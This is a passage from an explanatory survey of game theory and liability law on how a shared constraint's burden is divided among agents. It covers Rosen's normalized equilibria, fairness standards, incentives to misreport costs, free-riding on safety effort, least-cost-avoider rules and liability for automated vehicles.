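Even when every assumption holds, the choice of method affects who bears the burden. Suppose both agents in the two-agent example start with nothing and take turns by Alatur and colleagues' rule. Agent 1 moves first because it would gain 1.5 and agent 2 only 0.5. Agent 1 then takes everything, whereas it would have received three quarters under a common price.

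## What has been proved about choosing a fair equilibrium

Most convergence proofs show convergence to the variational equilibrium, where all agents have the same multiplier for the shared constraint. Many engineers call this equilibrium fair. Mathematics can show how equal multipliers divide the burden and what a designer must know about the agents' costs for that division to be meaningful, but it can't settle whether the equilibrium is fair.

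### How Rosen's weights divide the burden

A shared constraint usually leaves many equilibria, and Rosen's 1965 paper picked out particular ones by fixing the ratios between the agents' multipliers. Each agent i has a positive weight rᵢ, and a GNE is a normalized equilibrium for these weights if

r₁λ₁ = r₂λ₂ = … = rₙλₙ.

Only the ratios between the weights matter. Equal weights make the multipliers equal, which gives the variational equilibrium, one of many normalized equilibria. A designer can choose the weights by hand, but some learning systems adjust similar responsibility shares during training.

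In the two-agent example, the multipliers are λ₁ = 3b₁ and λ₂ = b₂, and the burdens add up to 1. The condition on the weights then gives

b₁ = r₂/(3r₁ + r₂) and b₂ = 3r₁/(3r₁ + r₂).

Increasing an agent's relative weight reduces its burden. With equal weights, agent 1 bears 0.25 and agent 2 bears 0.75. If agent 2's weight is three times agent 1's, each bears half, and if it is nine times as large, agent 1 bears 0.75 and agent 2 bears 0.25.

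Every split in which both agents give something up is a normalized equilibrium for some positive weights, but the two endpoints are not. When agent 1 has the whole unit, its multiplier is 0 and agent 2's is 1, and no positive weights make r₁ × 0 equal to r₂ × 1. Changing the weights can bring the split arbitrarily close to that endpoint but cannot reach it.

Shikhman (2022), in *On Local Uniqueness of Normalized Nash Equilibria*, sets out Rosen's proof that a normalized equilibrium exists for every choice of positive weights. The proof assumes that each cost is convex in the agent's own action, that the permitted joint choices form a bounded convex set, and that some joint choice satisfies every constraint with room to spare. It starts from an arbitrary joint choice x and looks for the permitted joint choice y that minimizes

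r₁J₁(y₁, x₋₁) + r₂J₂(y₂, x₋₂) + … + rₙJₙ(yₙ, x₋ₙ).

Each term is one agent's cost when it takes a new action and the others keep theirs. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that this step leaves some joint choice unchanged. Because the step minimizes a single sum, it produces a single multiplier Λ for the shared constraint. Dividing agent i's part of the optimality condition by rᵢ gives that agent's own condition, with multiplier λᵢ = Λ/rᵢ. The weights thus put the agents' costs on a common scale.

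With several shared constraints, the same exchange rates apply to all of them, which rules out some ordinary compromises. Suppose two agents share a cap on power and an identical cap on parking space. Agent 1 gives up 0.75 of a unit of power and 0.25 of a unit of space, while agent 2 gives up 0.25 of a unit of power and 0.75 of a unit of space. This is a GNE, but agent 1's multiplier is nine times agent 2's for power and equal to it for space, so no set of weights produces this equilibrium.

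Shikhman's own results concern nonconvex constraints, such as a minimum distance. For given weights, the normalized equilibria are then typically isolated points, and exceptional games become regular after arbitrarily small changes to their functions. There can still be several equilibria for the same weights. Suppose two robots on a line both have position 0 as their goal, with losses of (3/2)x₁² and (1/2)x₂², and must stay at least a metre apart. With equal multipliers, robot 1 is a quarter of a metre from the goal and robot 2 is three quarters of a metre from it, but robot 1 can be on either side. The weights determine these distances but not the order of the robots, which is what matters in a narrow corridor.

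### The case for a single price

*The Limits of “Fairness” of the Variational Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Hall, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025) collects the reasons engineers have given for using the variational equilibrium. Papers on autonomous driving, supply chains and traffic routing call it fair. Papers on energy trading and on the pricing of railway track time call it both fair and efficient. Work on electric-vehicle charging instead cites its existence and uniqueness, and the papers it lists on wireless communication and environmental games give no reason.

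The fairness argument is that a planner who cannot tell the agents apart has no reason to assign one a higher multiplier than another. Hall and colleagues compare the common multiplier to the market-clearing price in a competitive market, where everyone pays the same per unit regardless of need.

A more practical argument for the variational equilibrium is that, when only one exists, the designer can work out its properties before anyone runs an algorithm. This is impossible for a method whose end point varies with its starting point. Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017), in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*, study games in which each agent's cost depends on its own action and the population's average action. With convex costs and constraints, a variational equilibrium exists if each agent's action set is bounded, and only one exists if the game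 is strongly monotone.

The single price also suits large systems, because agents can respond to a broadcast price without revealing their cost functions or private constraints. Paccagnan and colleagues apply this to charging vehicles and to drivers choosing routes under limits on road access, using data from the German city of Oldenburg. They also prove that in large populations the variational Nash equilibrium is close to a Wardrop equilibrium, in which agents ignore their own effect on the average, as in a market where nobody can influence the price. The distance between the two is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of agents, provided the strength of monotonicity does not fall as the population grows.

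Paccagnan and colleagues describe the variational equilibrium as an equal split of the burden of the constraint, because each agent contributes equally to the average. But the agents need not give up equal amounts. In the two-agent example, equal weights leave agent 2 with three times agent 1's burden.

The strongest mathematical point in favour of the variational equilibrium is its efficiency. Hall and colleagues prove that it minimizes the total cost when the costs are decoupled, meaning that each agent's cost depends only on its own action. A planner minimizing J₁(x₁) + J₂(x₂) + … under the shared limit would put one multiplier on the limit and balance every agent's marginal cost against it. The resulting equations also define the variational equilibrium. In the two-agent example, they give the lowest possible total, 0.375.

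Other equilibria can be far worse. If agent 2 takes the whole unit, the total cost is (1 + a₁/a₂) times the minimum. This multiple is 4 when the factors are 3 and 1 and 301 when they are 300 and 1, and it has no upper limit.

### What happens when one cost changes scale

All of this takes the numbers in the cost functions at face value. Hall and colleagues show what that involves with their two charging vehicles, which share one unit of charge. The paper's figures correspond to a cost for vehicle i of

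Jᵢ = (1 − uᵢ)² + 0.2uᵢ(u₁ + u₂),

where uᵢ is the vehicle's charge. The first term is the loss from falling short of a full unit and the second is the electricity bill. When the station is fully used, the multipliers are

λ₁ = 1.8 − 2.2u₁ and λ₂ = 1.8 − 2.2u₂.

A split is a GNE if neither multiplier is negative, so vehicle 1 can get anything from 0.182 to 0.818. At the variational equilibrium, each vehicle gets 0.5.

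Multiplying vehicle 1's cost by 3 also triples its multiplier but doesn't change the multiplier's sign anywhere, so the range of equilibria stays the same. At the even split, however, the multipliers are now 2.1 and 0.7, and they become equal only when vehicle 1 gets about 0.659 and vehicle 2 about 0.341. A driver who minimizes 3J₁ makes the same choices as one who minimizes J₁, so an observer could not tell from the vehicles' behaviour whether the right factor was 1 or 3.

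The general proof is short. In a GNE each agent has its own multiplier, so if its cost triples, its multiplier can triple too and every equation still holds. At a variational equilibrium all agents share one multiplier, which can be rescaled to match a factor common to all of their costs but not a different factor for each. Hall and colleagues add that the set of GNEs stays the same even under a nonlinear change, such as taking the logarithm of one agent's positive costs, as long as the agents don't choose at random.

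Multiplying each agent's cost by rᵢ and then calculating the variational equilibrium gives the normalized equilibrium of the original game with weights rᵢ. Whoever decides how to measure the agents' costs is therefore choosing Rosen's weights, perhaps without knowing it, and "equal weights" has no meaning until somebody has fixed the units of those costs.

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individuals' interests into one decision, has names for the kinds of comparison a method relies on. Each name corresponds to a set of changes in the cost functions that must not affect the result. In the table, a and aᵢ are positive numbers, and a subscript means the number can differ between agents.

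| Level of comparability | Changes that must not matter | What can be compared across agents | Methods that need this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal non-comparability | aᵢJᵢ + bᵢ | Neither levels nor differences of cost | Nash bargaining |
| Cardinal unit comparability | aJᵢ + bᵢ | Differences of cost | Variational equilibrium, lowest total cost |
| Cardinal full comparability | aJᵢ + b | Levels and differences of cost | Lowest cost for the worst-off agent |

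At the middle level, a designer must be able to say that one more minute of delay is three times as bad for the loaded robot as for the empty one, but doesn't need to be able to say which robot is worse off overall. Hall and colleagues call this one of the strongest comparability assumptions. They say that to justify it, a planner would need reports that agents cannot manipulate, cost functions flexible enough to represent the real losses, and enough data to calibrate the agents' scales against each other.

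Some applications may meet these conditions. If one company owns both robots and pays a known penalty for each late package, the factor 3 is an accounting fact. Such a factor is harder to determine for charging vehicles. Hall and colleagues point out that drivers may care about extra kilometres rather than extra kilowatt-hours, in which case the scale of each cost depends on how much energy the car uses. They also simulate three vehicles and vary how much charge each one has on arrival. When the second and third arrive with batteries at 0.25 and 0.5 while the first is still empty, the first vehicle's share rises considerably. Some people would call that a response to need and others a reward for not charging at home, but the calculation is the same either way.

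### Several fair ways to divide one unit

In the two-agent example, one can calculate the split each standard of fairness implies and how much it depends on agent 1's cost factor, a₁. Agent 2's factor is always 1, and the entries give agent 1's share of the unit.

| Standard | a₁ = 1 | a₁ = 3 | a₁ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal multipliers, lowest total cost | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Equal costs | 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.75 |
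| Nash bargaining from nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal burdens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a₁ = 3, equalising the two agents' costs raises the total cost about 7 per cent above the minimum, and equalising their burdens raises it by a third. The equal-cost split also minimises the worst-off agent's loss, because any other split makes one agent worse off than either is under equal costs.

Nash bargaining, which John Nash proposed in 1950, starts from a benchmark that applies if the agents fail to agree. It picks the outcome with the largest product of the agents' gains over that benchmark. Let the benchmark be that both give up everything. Agent i then gains (aᵢ/2)(1 − bᵢ²), and the product of the two gains is

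(a₁a₂/4)(1 − b₁²)(1 − b₂²).

The cost factors multiply every product by the same amount, so changing them doesn't affect which product is largest. Since b₂ = 1 − b₁, the rest equals p(2 + p), where p = b₁b₂, and p is largest when both burdens are one half. Each agent then avoids three quarters of the loss it would have suffered without an agreement.

The result coincides with equal burdens only because the two cost functions have the same shape. It also depends heavily on the benchmark. If agent 2 already held half a unit and agent 1 held nothing when they began to bargain, the same rule would give agent 2 about 0.73, again for any cost factors. Nash bargaining avoids having to decide whose loss counts for more, but somebody still has to decide what each agent is entitled to without an agreement. For a new charging station, "nobody charges" is a natural benchmark. For two vehicles on a collision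 course, the corresponding benchmark would be a crash, and the rule might then favor the car that would suffer less damage.

### How an agent gains by exaggerating

A standard that uses cost factors gives agents a reason to misreport them. Under the variational equilibrium, agent 1's share is â/(â + 1) if it reports the factor â and agent 2 reports its true factor of 1. If agent 1 claims 9 instead of its true factor of 3, its share rises from 0.75 to 0.9 and its true loss falls from 0.094 to 0.015. Agent 2's loss grows from 0.281 to 0.405. The total true loss rises to 0.42, but a designer who believes the reports thinks the total is as low as possible.

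Agent 2 has the same incentive, because each agent's share grows with its own report, whatever the other claims. If the rules allow factors of up to 10, both will claim 10 and get half a unit each. The division is then equal whatever the agents' needs are, although the designer meant to take those needs into account.

Equalizing costs is a little less sensitive, with the claim of 9 moving agent 1's share from 0.634 to 0.75. The Nash bargaining solution does not depend on the factor, so exaggerating it gains agent 1 nothing. But the solution does depend on the shape of the cost function, and agent 1 can gain by misreporting that. Suppose it claims that its loss is proportional to its burden, when the loss actually grows with the square of the burden. The product to maximize becomes x₁(1 − x₁²), up to a constant, and agent 1 receives 1/√3, or about 0.577, instead of 0.5.

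Charging real money for the resource changes the incentive, because a higher claim then leads to a higher bill. Suppose agents pay the common multiplier as a price per unit of the resource, measured in the same unit as their losses. With an honest report, agent 1 gets 0.75 at a price of 0.75, and its loss and payment total 0.656. With a report of 1.5, it gets only 0.6, but the price also falls to 0.6 and the total falls to 0.6, so it gains by understating its need. This incentive shrinks as the number of agents grows, because one buyer among thousands hardly moves the price. Payments also provide a common unit of sorts, which is part of the appeal of auctioning responsibility among robots. However, how much an owner will pay to avoid a delay depends on the owner's wealth as well as the harm the delay does.

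### Choosing an equilibrium by an explicit standard

Hall and colleagues propose to settle the standard first and then look for the equilibrium that meets it best. They call the result a fair generalized Nash equilibrium, or f-GNE. It solves

minimize f(x) over all joint choices x that are generalized Nash equilibria,

where f is the chosen measure of unfairness or cost. This is a two-level problem. The lower level contains the agents, who look after their own interests, and the upper level contains the designer, who can choose only among outcomes that no agent wants to leave. The variational equilibrium is the solution when f is the total cost and the costs are decoupled.

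The charging game with vehicle 1's cost tripled shows how much the choice of f matters when costs are coupled. The variational equilibrium gives vehicle 1 a share of 0.659, but the total cost is lowest at 0.7. They differ because each vehicle ignores how its demand raises the other's bill, and vehicle 2's demand does more harm since vehicle 1's bill counts three times. Minimizing the cost of the worse-off vehicle gives vehicle 1 about 0.762, and Nash bargaining from an empty station still gives it 0.5.

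Hall and colleagues also list Jain's index and alpha fairness. Jain's index comes from telecommunications and equals 1 when all costs are the same. Alpha fairness is a family of measures, and changing its parameter shifts the favoured outcome from the lowest total cost, through Nash bargaining, towards the best result for the worst-off. Hall and colleagues class both under full comparability, but strictly the designer also needs a meaningful zero, such as "no delay", because adding the same constant to everyone's cost can change which outcome these measures favour.

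Sometimes no equilibrium meets the chosen standard of fairness. Hall and colleagues show this in a variant where vehicle 1 needs 1.2 units of charge and vehicle 2 needs 0.8, by gradually raising the station's capacity. Up to a capacity of about 1.3, the two vehicles' costs can be made equal. Beyond that, equal costs would require vehicle 1 to take more charge than is best for it at the going price, so it would cut back and the outcome would not be an equilibrium. Above about 1.54, the limit no longer binds, only one equilibrium is left, and every standard leads to it.

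Finding an f-GNE is difficult because the set of equilibria usually has no simple description. With a single shared constraint, however, nearly every equilibrium is a normalized equilibrium for some choice of Rosen's weights, so a computer can try different weights, calculate the equilibrium for each and keep the best. For n agents, this means searching over n − 1 ratios. The exceptions are equilibria where the limit binds but an agent's multiplier is zero, like the endpoints of the two-agent example. A search over positive weights may miss these, and Hall and colleagues note that each problem needs its own analysis to show whether this matters.

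In a game with quadratic costs and several linear constraints, an agent's best response follows a linear formula as long as the same constraints bind, and switches to another when a different set binds. A computer can list these formulas in advance, combine one from each agent and solve for the joint choices that satisfy all of them. A combination may yield no equilibrium, one, or a family of them. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of constraints and agents. With five constraints, each agent has up to 32 formulas, so three agents have up to 32,768 combinations.

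The standard of fairness determines how much computation remains once the system is running. If the standard is the lowest total cost, the best member of each family usually follows a linear rule that a controller can look up. If the standard is how well the worst-off agent does, the controller may have to solve a small optimization problem each time. Nash bargaining needs the least information about how costs compare, but in these games it can be the hardest to compute, because it can lead to a problem with many local optima, on which ordinary methods may get stuck.

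*Approximating the set of Nash equilibria for convex games* (Feinstein, Hey and Rudloff, 2024) presents a way to approximate all equilibria at once. Each agent is assigned a problem with several objectives, which are to minimize the other agents' actions, the negatives of those actions, and the agent's own cost. Any change in the others' actions worsens one of the first two objectives, so the only possible improvement is a better response by the agent itself. A joint choice of actions is an equilibrium if it can't be improved in any agent's problem. The algorithm returns a set that contains every true equilibrium and no point at which an agent could gain more than a chosen ε.

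A designer could search that set for the fairest outcome, to within the error ε. The guarantee covers shared limits with flat boundaries, such as a cap on a total, but only if each agent's cost is jointly convex in all agents' actions. The charging game does not meet this condition, because each vehicle's bill includes the product of its own charge and the other's.

### When equal multipliers still leave a choice

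The variational equilibrium may not be unique when costs are linear rather than curved. Suppose two companies want the same data set, which someone will produce for a total payment of at least 1. Company i pays cᵢ, so the shared constraint is c₁ + c₂ ≥ 1, and each company wants to pay less. Every split of a total payment of 1 is a GNE, and every split is also variational. If both companies pay something, a small drop in the required total would save either company exactly that amount, so both multipliers are 1. If one company pays everything, its multiplier is 1, and the other company can be assigned a multiplier of 1 too because it can't pay less than zero.

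Wadhwa and Dong (2020), in *Failure of Equilibrium Selection Methods for Multiple-Principal, Multiple-Agent Problems*, prove a much more general version. In their model, several buyers offer contracts to several data sources, which then decide how much effort to put into data quality. Data are non-rivalrous, so one buyer's use leaves just as much for the others. Each contract has a fixed payment, which persuades the source to take part, and a variable payment, which determines its effort. Shifting some of the fixed payment from one buyer to another changes nobody's effort, so there are infinitely many GNEs. In general, neither variational nor normalized equilibria narrow them down to one, so the theory can't be used to predict which buyers will pay and which will free-ride.

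Safety often resembles a public good, because a collision that one driver prevents is prevented for both. If two robots lose the same fixed amount per second of waiting, equal multipliers do not determine who should wait. If the amounts differ even slightly, the robot that loses less bears the whole delay. The variational equilibrium gives a moderate, stable division only when each additional unit of restraint harms an agent more than the last.

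Someone then has to choose among the variational equilibria. The usual proposal is to minimize one additional function over them, but Matsuo, Kume and Yamada (2025), in *Hierarchical Variational Inequality Problem for Noncooperative Game-theoretic Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, object that this requires a centre that all agents trust to design the function without bias. They suggest instead that each agent bring a second cost function, which can be unrelated to its first. The agents then play a second game with these costs, choosing only among the variational equilibria of the first game, and seek a variational equilibrium of the second. If all agents bring the same function, the method reduces to the usual proposal. Matsuo and colleagues also give an algorithm and prove that it converges to a solution.

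The second game removes the need for a trusted designer of the final criterion, but it has the same problem with scales. The condition that the outcome stay within the old set is itself a shared constraint, and picking a variational equilibrium under it assumes that the agents' second cost functions are comparable. An agent that triples its second cost function can shift the result just as vehicle 1 did. In the example of the two companies, if each again wants to pay as little as possible, the second game has the same solutions as the first, so it doesn't help choose among them. It helps only if the agents care about something new, such as avoiding a very uneven bill.

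### What a comparison of costs leaves out

All standards based on cost functions are welfarist, meaning that they judge an outcome only by how well each individual fares in it. Hall and colleagues adopt welfarism because it fits naturally with optimization, and they mention procedural fairness as an alternative. The restriction is serious for safety limits. Suppose that the loaded robot in the corridor, which loses 3 by waiting, is there only because it ignored a stop signal. The losses from waiting are still 3 and 1, so every welfarist standard gives the same result as before. A designer could lower the factor 3 to penalize the robot, but the number would then no longer measure what the robot loses.

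Some procedures need no cost figures. "Whoever arrives first goes first" requires only a clock, and an agent can't improve its position by exaggerating its needs, although it may start to hurry. A coin toss gives both robots the same chance, and over many meetings they could also take turns. If the figures 3 and 1 are right and in the same unit, taking turns costs an average of 2 per meeting, while always letting the loaded robot through costs 1. Legal scholars who favour the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost, would make the empty robot wait at every meeting. This halves the cost compared with taking turns, but the empty robot's owner bears all of it.

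## Economic models of relying on others' caution

A hard limit rewards the agent that commits first. In the two-agent example, that agent takes the whole unit because it knows the other will respect the limit. Agent 1 loses 1.5 by being second and agent 2 loses 0.5, so each would spend up to that amount to be first. This race uses up resources without producing any more charge.

The first mover's advantage depends on how much the follower will give up to stay within the limit, so an agent that everyone expects to obey no matter what it loses is the easiest to exploit. If a penalty of 1 per unit of excess replaces the hard limit, agent 1 takes at least two thirds of a unit even if agent 2 has already taken the whole unit. Agent 2 would also incur the penalty, so when it moves first it does best to commit to one third. Agent 1 can still claim the whole unit by moving first, because agent 2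 never gains more than 1 per unit by exceeding the limit.

### Why an agent would accept a shared limit

A self-interested agent needs some reason to obey if obedience can require so much sacrifice. *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint* (Braouezec and Kiani, 2021) starts with individual constraints, such as a consumer's budget, and derives a shared constraint by requiring every agent to respect all of them, including other agents' constraints.

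In one of Braouezec and Kiani's examples, two agents choose numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. Agent 1's cost is x₁ + x₂ and agent 2's is x₂ − x₁, so each wants its own number to be low. Agent 1 must keep the sum at 1 or below, and agent 2 must keep it at ½ or above. If each respects only its own constraint, agent 1 chooses 0 and agent 2 has to choose ½, which is the only equilibrium. If both agree to respect both constraints, agent 1 must make up any amount by which agent 2's number falls short of ½. Braouezec and Kiani point out that x₁ = ½ and x₂ = 0 is then also an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, so is every other way of splitting the ½ between the two agents.

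They prove that this happens in general. Every equilibrium under individual constraints remains an equilibrium under the shared constraint derived from them, but new ones may appear. At an equilibrium under individual constraints, all the constraints already hold and no agent can gain by a permitted change. The shared constraint only removes options, so it cannot create a profitable change. But it can remove every profitable change from some other outcome, which makes that outcome an equilibrium too.

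An agreement can also produce an equilibrium where none existed. Braouezec and Kiani consider countries that profit from burning fossil fuel. Suppose country 1 must keep its own emissions at 3 or below, and country 2 must keep the two countries' combined emissions at 2 or below. Country 1 emits 3, so country 2 breaks its limit even if it emits nothing. If both countries accept both limits, every division of the 2 units is an equilibrium. The agreement makes the combined limit achievable but leaves the division of the burden as open as in the two-agent example.

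Such an agreement must be binding, because an agent can gain by breaking it. In the first example, when the choices are ½ and 0, agent 1 would save ½ by dropping to 0 and leaving agent 2 in breach. Braouezec and Kiani distinguish external coercion, in which an enforcer punishes breaches, from internal coercion, in which the agents bind themselves without an enforcer, as countries do in some treaties. They assume the agents have reached a binding agreement and do not model how. Their theorem therefore describes what happens if agents commit to respecting the limit, but gives no reason for them to commit.

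### Three ways in which safety can depend on effort

Agents often affect a risk by degrees, with no fixed limit. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) studies agents who each choose how much effort to put into keeping a shared system working. Agent i values a working system at vᵢ, and its payoff is vᵢ times the probability that the system works, minus the cost of its own effort. For example, suppose there are two agents with v₁ = 8 and v₂ = 4, each unit of effort costs 1, and the system works with probability 1 − e⁻ᵗ, where t depends on both agents' efforts.

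Varian distinguishes three ways of combining efforts and illustrates them with city walls. If everyone works on a single wall, its strength depends on their total effort. If the enemy attacks at the lowest point, only the smallest effort matters ("weakest link"). If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters ("best shot"). The corridor is a best-shot problem because only one robot needs to wait.

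| t is | Efforts of agents 1 and 2 at equilibrium | Chance of failure | Efforts with the highest total payoff | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2.08 and 0 | 12.5% | 2.48 in total | 8.3% |
| Lowest effort | Any common level from 0 to 1.39 | 100% to 25% | 1.79 each | 16.7% |
| Highest effort | 2.08 and 0, or 0 and 1.39 | 12.5% or 25% | 2.48 by one agent | 8.3% |

In the total-effort case, agent i wants more effort as long as vᵢe⁻ᵗ, the benefit of another unit, exceeds its cost of 1. Agent 2 therefore wants a total of ln 4, or 1.39, and agent 1 wants ln 8, or 2.08. Once agent 1 has supplied 2.08 units, agent 2 would gain only 0.5 from another unit, so it supplies nothing and free-rides on agent 1. A planner would count both agents' benefits and continue to ln 12, or 2.48. The loss is small here, with a total payoff of 8.42 instead of 8.52, but it grows with the size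 of the group. With ten agents who each value the system at 8, the equilibrium total is still 2.08, while the best total is 4.38.

The agent with the higher cost may also end up doing all the work. If agent 1's effort cost 1.5 per unit, agent 2 could do the same work for a third less. Agent 1 would still supply all the effort, because its benefit per unit of cost would be 5.3, compared with 4 for agent 2.

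Nobody can free-ride in the weakest-link case, because the laxer agent's effort determines everyone's safety. Each agent matches the other up to the level it wants for itself, so every shared level from zero to 1.39, the level agent 2 wants, is an equilibrium. At zero, the system is certain to fail and neither agent can improve matters alone. Varian considers the highest level the natural prediction because both agents prefer it to all the others. Even that level is below the 1.79 that would maximize their total payoff.

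Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent to total effort, where the agent with the highest benefit per unit of cost does everything. But with the numbers here, there is a second equilibrium, in which agent 2 supplies 1.39 and agent 1 does nothing, for a payoff of 6. To improve safety, agent 1 would have to supply the full 2.08 itself, since its effort doesn't add to agent 2's, and its payoff would fall to 4.92. In this second equilibrium, the system is twice as likely to fail as when agent 1 does the work. Agent 1 would step in only if agent 2 cared much less about safety, for instance if v₂ were 2.

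Letting one agent move first can also produce this worse outcome in the total-effort case. If agent 1 can commit to doing nothing, agent 2 supplies 1.39, and agent 1 again gets 6. When both choose at once, agent 1 cannot credibly threaten to do nothing, because it would want to top up agent 2's effort. Varian therefore advises a designer who wants the highest safety to let the agent with the lower benefit per unit of cost move first. In the weakest-link case, either order removes the less safe equilibria, because the first mover chooses 1.39 and the other matches it.

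### The least-cost avoider

A designer can also change what the agents lose when the system fails. In Varian's total-effort case, it is enough to fine agent 1 after a failure by 4, the amount agent 2 loses. Agent 1 then acts as if it valued the system at 12 and supplies 2.48 units of effort. When effort costs differ, the fine should fall on the agent with the lowest cost.

The least-cost avoider principle in accident law likewise puts the loss on the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) gives the examples of two barges on a collision course and a diver and a swimmer in the same pool. In these cases, one party's care is enough, so care by both would be wasteful.

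The principle does not suit every accident. In Varian's weakest-link case, an agent that receives full compensation has no reason to make any effort, and without its effort the whole system fails. Varian recommends a negligence rule for this case. Under that rule, an agent pays for the other's loss only if it falls short of a set standard of effort. With the standard at 1.79, neither agent wants to do less if the other complies.

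Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa argue that the principle can fail even where one party's care is enough, because strangers don't know each other's costs. In their model, each party can prevent the accident at a fixed cost known only to itself. If neither does, a court later determines both costs and makes the party with the lower cost pay for the harm. Suppose the harm is 100 and each party's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. If the parties knew both costs, the one with the lower cost would act, at an average cost of 33. If they must decide at the same time without knowing each other's costs, the lowest possible average total cost of care and accidents is 50. They reach this minimum if each acts whenever its own cost is below 50, or if one always acts and the other never does.

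A party that does nothing pays only if the other also does nothing and has the higher cost. One party's care therefore also protects the other from liability, a benefit the careful party has no reason to count. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call the resulting lack of care the "tragedy of common safety". They multiply the probabilities of the two conditions, which gives the threshold c = 100(1 − c/100)², or about 38. The average total cost is then about 53 instead of 50.

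This multiplication is a mistake, because both conditions depend on the same unknown, the other party's cost. Suppose both parties act whenever their costs are below 50. If a party with a cost of exactly 50 does nothing, an accident happens only when the other's cost is above 50, and the first party is then always liable. It expects to pay 50, the same as its cost of acting, so the rule produces the right threshold. With unequal parties, the rule can still lead to a higher total cost than necessary. If party 2's cost lies between 0 and 80, party 1 acts below 37.5 and party 2 below 50, and the average total cost is 46, compared with 40 if party 2 always acted.

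Their argument is stronger when the parties act in turn and the second can see whether the first has acted. If the first has done nothing, the second should always act, because its cost is below the harm of 100. The first should act when its cost is below 50, the second's average. The average total cost would then be 37.5. Under the least-cost avoider principle, the first party acts only if its cost is below about 38, because it may be able to rely on the second. The second acts only if its cost is below about 62, because above that it hopes the court will find the first to be the cheaper avoider. Nearly a quarter of cases end in an accident, and the average total cost rises to about 43. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's formulas give thresholds of 29 and 59, which differ because of the same multiplication but lead to the same conclusion.

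The older legal doctrine of last clear chance makes the party with the last chance to prevent an accident pay for all the harm. The second party therefore always acts and the first never does, which prevents every accident but at an average cost of 50, a third more than necessary. The first party has the same advantage as the agent that takes the whole unit under a hard limit.

### Fines and repayment

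Fines avoid the problem because they depend on a party's conduct, whether or not an accident follows. A regulator could fine the first party 50 for doing nothing, and the second 100 if it does nothing after the first has failed to act. Each party then compares its own cost with a known fine and gains nothing by guessing the other's cost. The average cost of care is 37.5, which is optimal. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa add that somebody must insure the parties against the accident itself. A potential victim without insurance would face both the harm and the fine, which would distort its choice.

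The other remedy is to repay the cost of precautions. When the parties act in turn, a first party that does nothing repays whatever the second spends on preventing the accident, and the second is liable if the accident happens, so the second always acts. The first compares its own cost with the 50 it expects to repay, which again leads to the optimum.

Repayment also removes the reward for grabbing a shared resource first. If the first mover in the two-agent example had to repay the follower's loss, agent 1 would minimize

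(3/2)(1 − x₁)² + (1/2)x₁²

and take 0.75. If agent 2 moved first, it would take 0.25, so the division would be the same in either order. In the corridor, the loaded robot would go first and pay the empty one 1 for waiting. If the empty robot arrived first, it would wait, because 1 is less than the 3 it would otherwise owe. But the follower now loses nothing and the first mover bears the whole cost, so both may hang back.

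Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also propose a version for parties that act at the same time, in which the party with the lower cost repays the other for its precautions. Their proof that this version reaches the optimum relies on the multiplication described above. If the other party acts only when its cost is below 50, a party with a cost of 90 would have a 90 per cent chance of being repaid. Its expected cost would be 9 if it acted and 10 if it did nothing, so it would take precautions needlessly.

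One party's behaviour can also raise another's cost of taking care, which is a further reason to repay precautions. Dharmapala and Hoffmann (2002), in *Bilateral Accidents with Intrinsically Interdependent Costs of Precaution*, give the example of a driver who weaves between lanes without signalling. Others must watch more closely to keep a safe distance, even if no accident happens. Dharmapala and Hoffmann prove that when only one side suffers the accident losses, none of the standard liability rules leads both parties to take the best level of care, because those rules can shift the loss from an accident but not the cost of avoiding one. A rule that also makes victims pay non-negligent injurers after each accident would work, though it differs greatly from existing law. If both sides suffer losses and both can sue, all negligence-based rules work.

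### Human drivers and the maker of automated vehicles

Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, apply liability rules to traffic in which some cars drive themselves. In their game, a lawmaker first sets standards of care. A single manufacturer then chooses the quality of its vehicles' sensors, and human drivers choose how much care to take. If a human with care level h crashes into an automated vehicle with care level m, the human bears the share

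km / (km + h)

of the loss, where k is the ratio of the standard for humans to the standard for vehicles. With equal standards, a human who is half as careful as the vehicle pays two thirds. Halving k reduces that share to one half.

A more careful automated vehicle increases the human driver's share of the loss from a crash, but it also makes crashes less likely and less severe. On balance, the drivers in the simulations take less care. As automated vehicles grow from almost none to about 70 per cent of traffic, the manufacturer makes them more careful and human drivers become less careful around them. Above that level, both trends reverse slightly, because further spending on sensors saves the manufacturer too little in crash losses. Humans take less care when they meet an automated vehicle than when they meet another human.

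Despite this, the total crash rate and the total social cost fall as the share of automated vehicles grows, because the drivers' response offsets only part of the safety gain. This result depends on the manufacturer being careful. When Di and colleagues make the manufacturer give much more weight to sensor costs, its vehicles become less careful than humans. Human drivers then take more care to compensate, but the crash rate still rises until automated vehicles make up about 40 per cent of traffic.

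Separate lanes, which prevent encounters between humans and automated vehicles, have a similar drawback. The manufacturer no longer has to pay for crashes with humans, so it buys cheaper sensors. Below a share of about 60 per cent, the total crash rate is higher than in mixed traffic, although the social cost is lower.

The lawmaker in the model minimizes the combined cost of crashes and care. The lawmaker's best policy is to hold humans to the higher standard while they are in the majority and automated vehicles to the higher standard once they exceed half of traffic. Compared with equal standards, this slightly lowers the social cost but slightly raises the crash rate while humans are in the majority. A very strict policy towards automated vehicles (k = 0.2) makes them highly careful and leaves human drivers taking little care throughout.

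These results come from simulations, and Di and colleagues chose the cost functions partly so that the game would have exactly one equilibrium. The model also assumes that drivers always recognize an automated vehicle and that meeting one doesn't change how they treat other humans. The calibration mistakenly puts the human crash rate at 0.08 per encounter, when the data, 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents, give 0.008. The model therefore gives a reason to expect drivers to take less care, but its percentages are not forecasts.

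### Chains of AI developers and deployers

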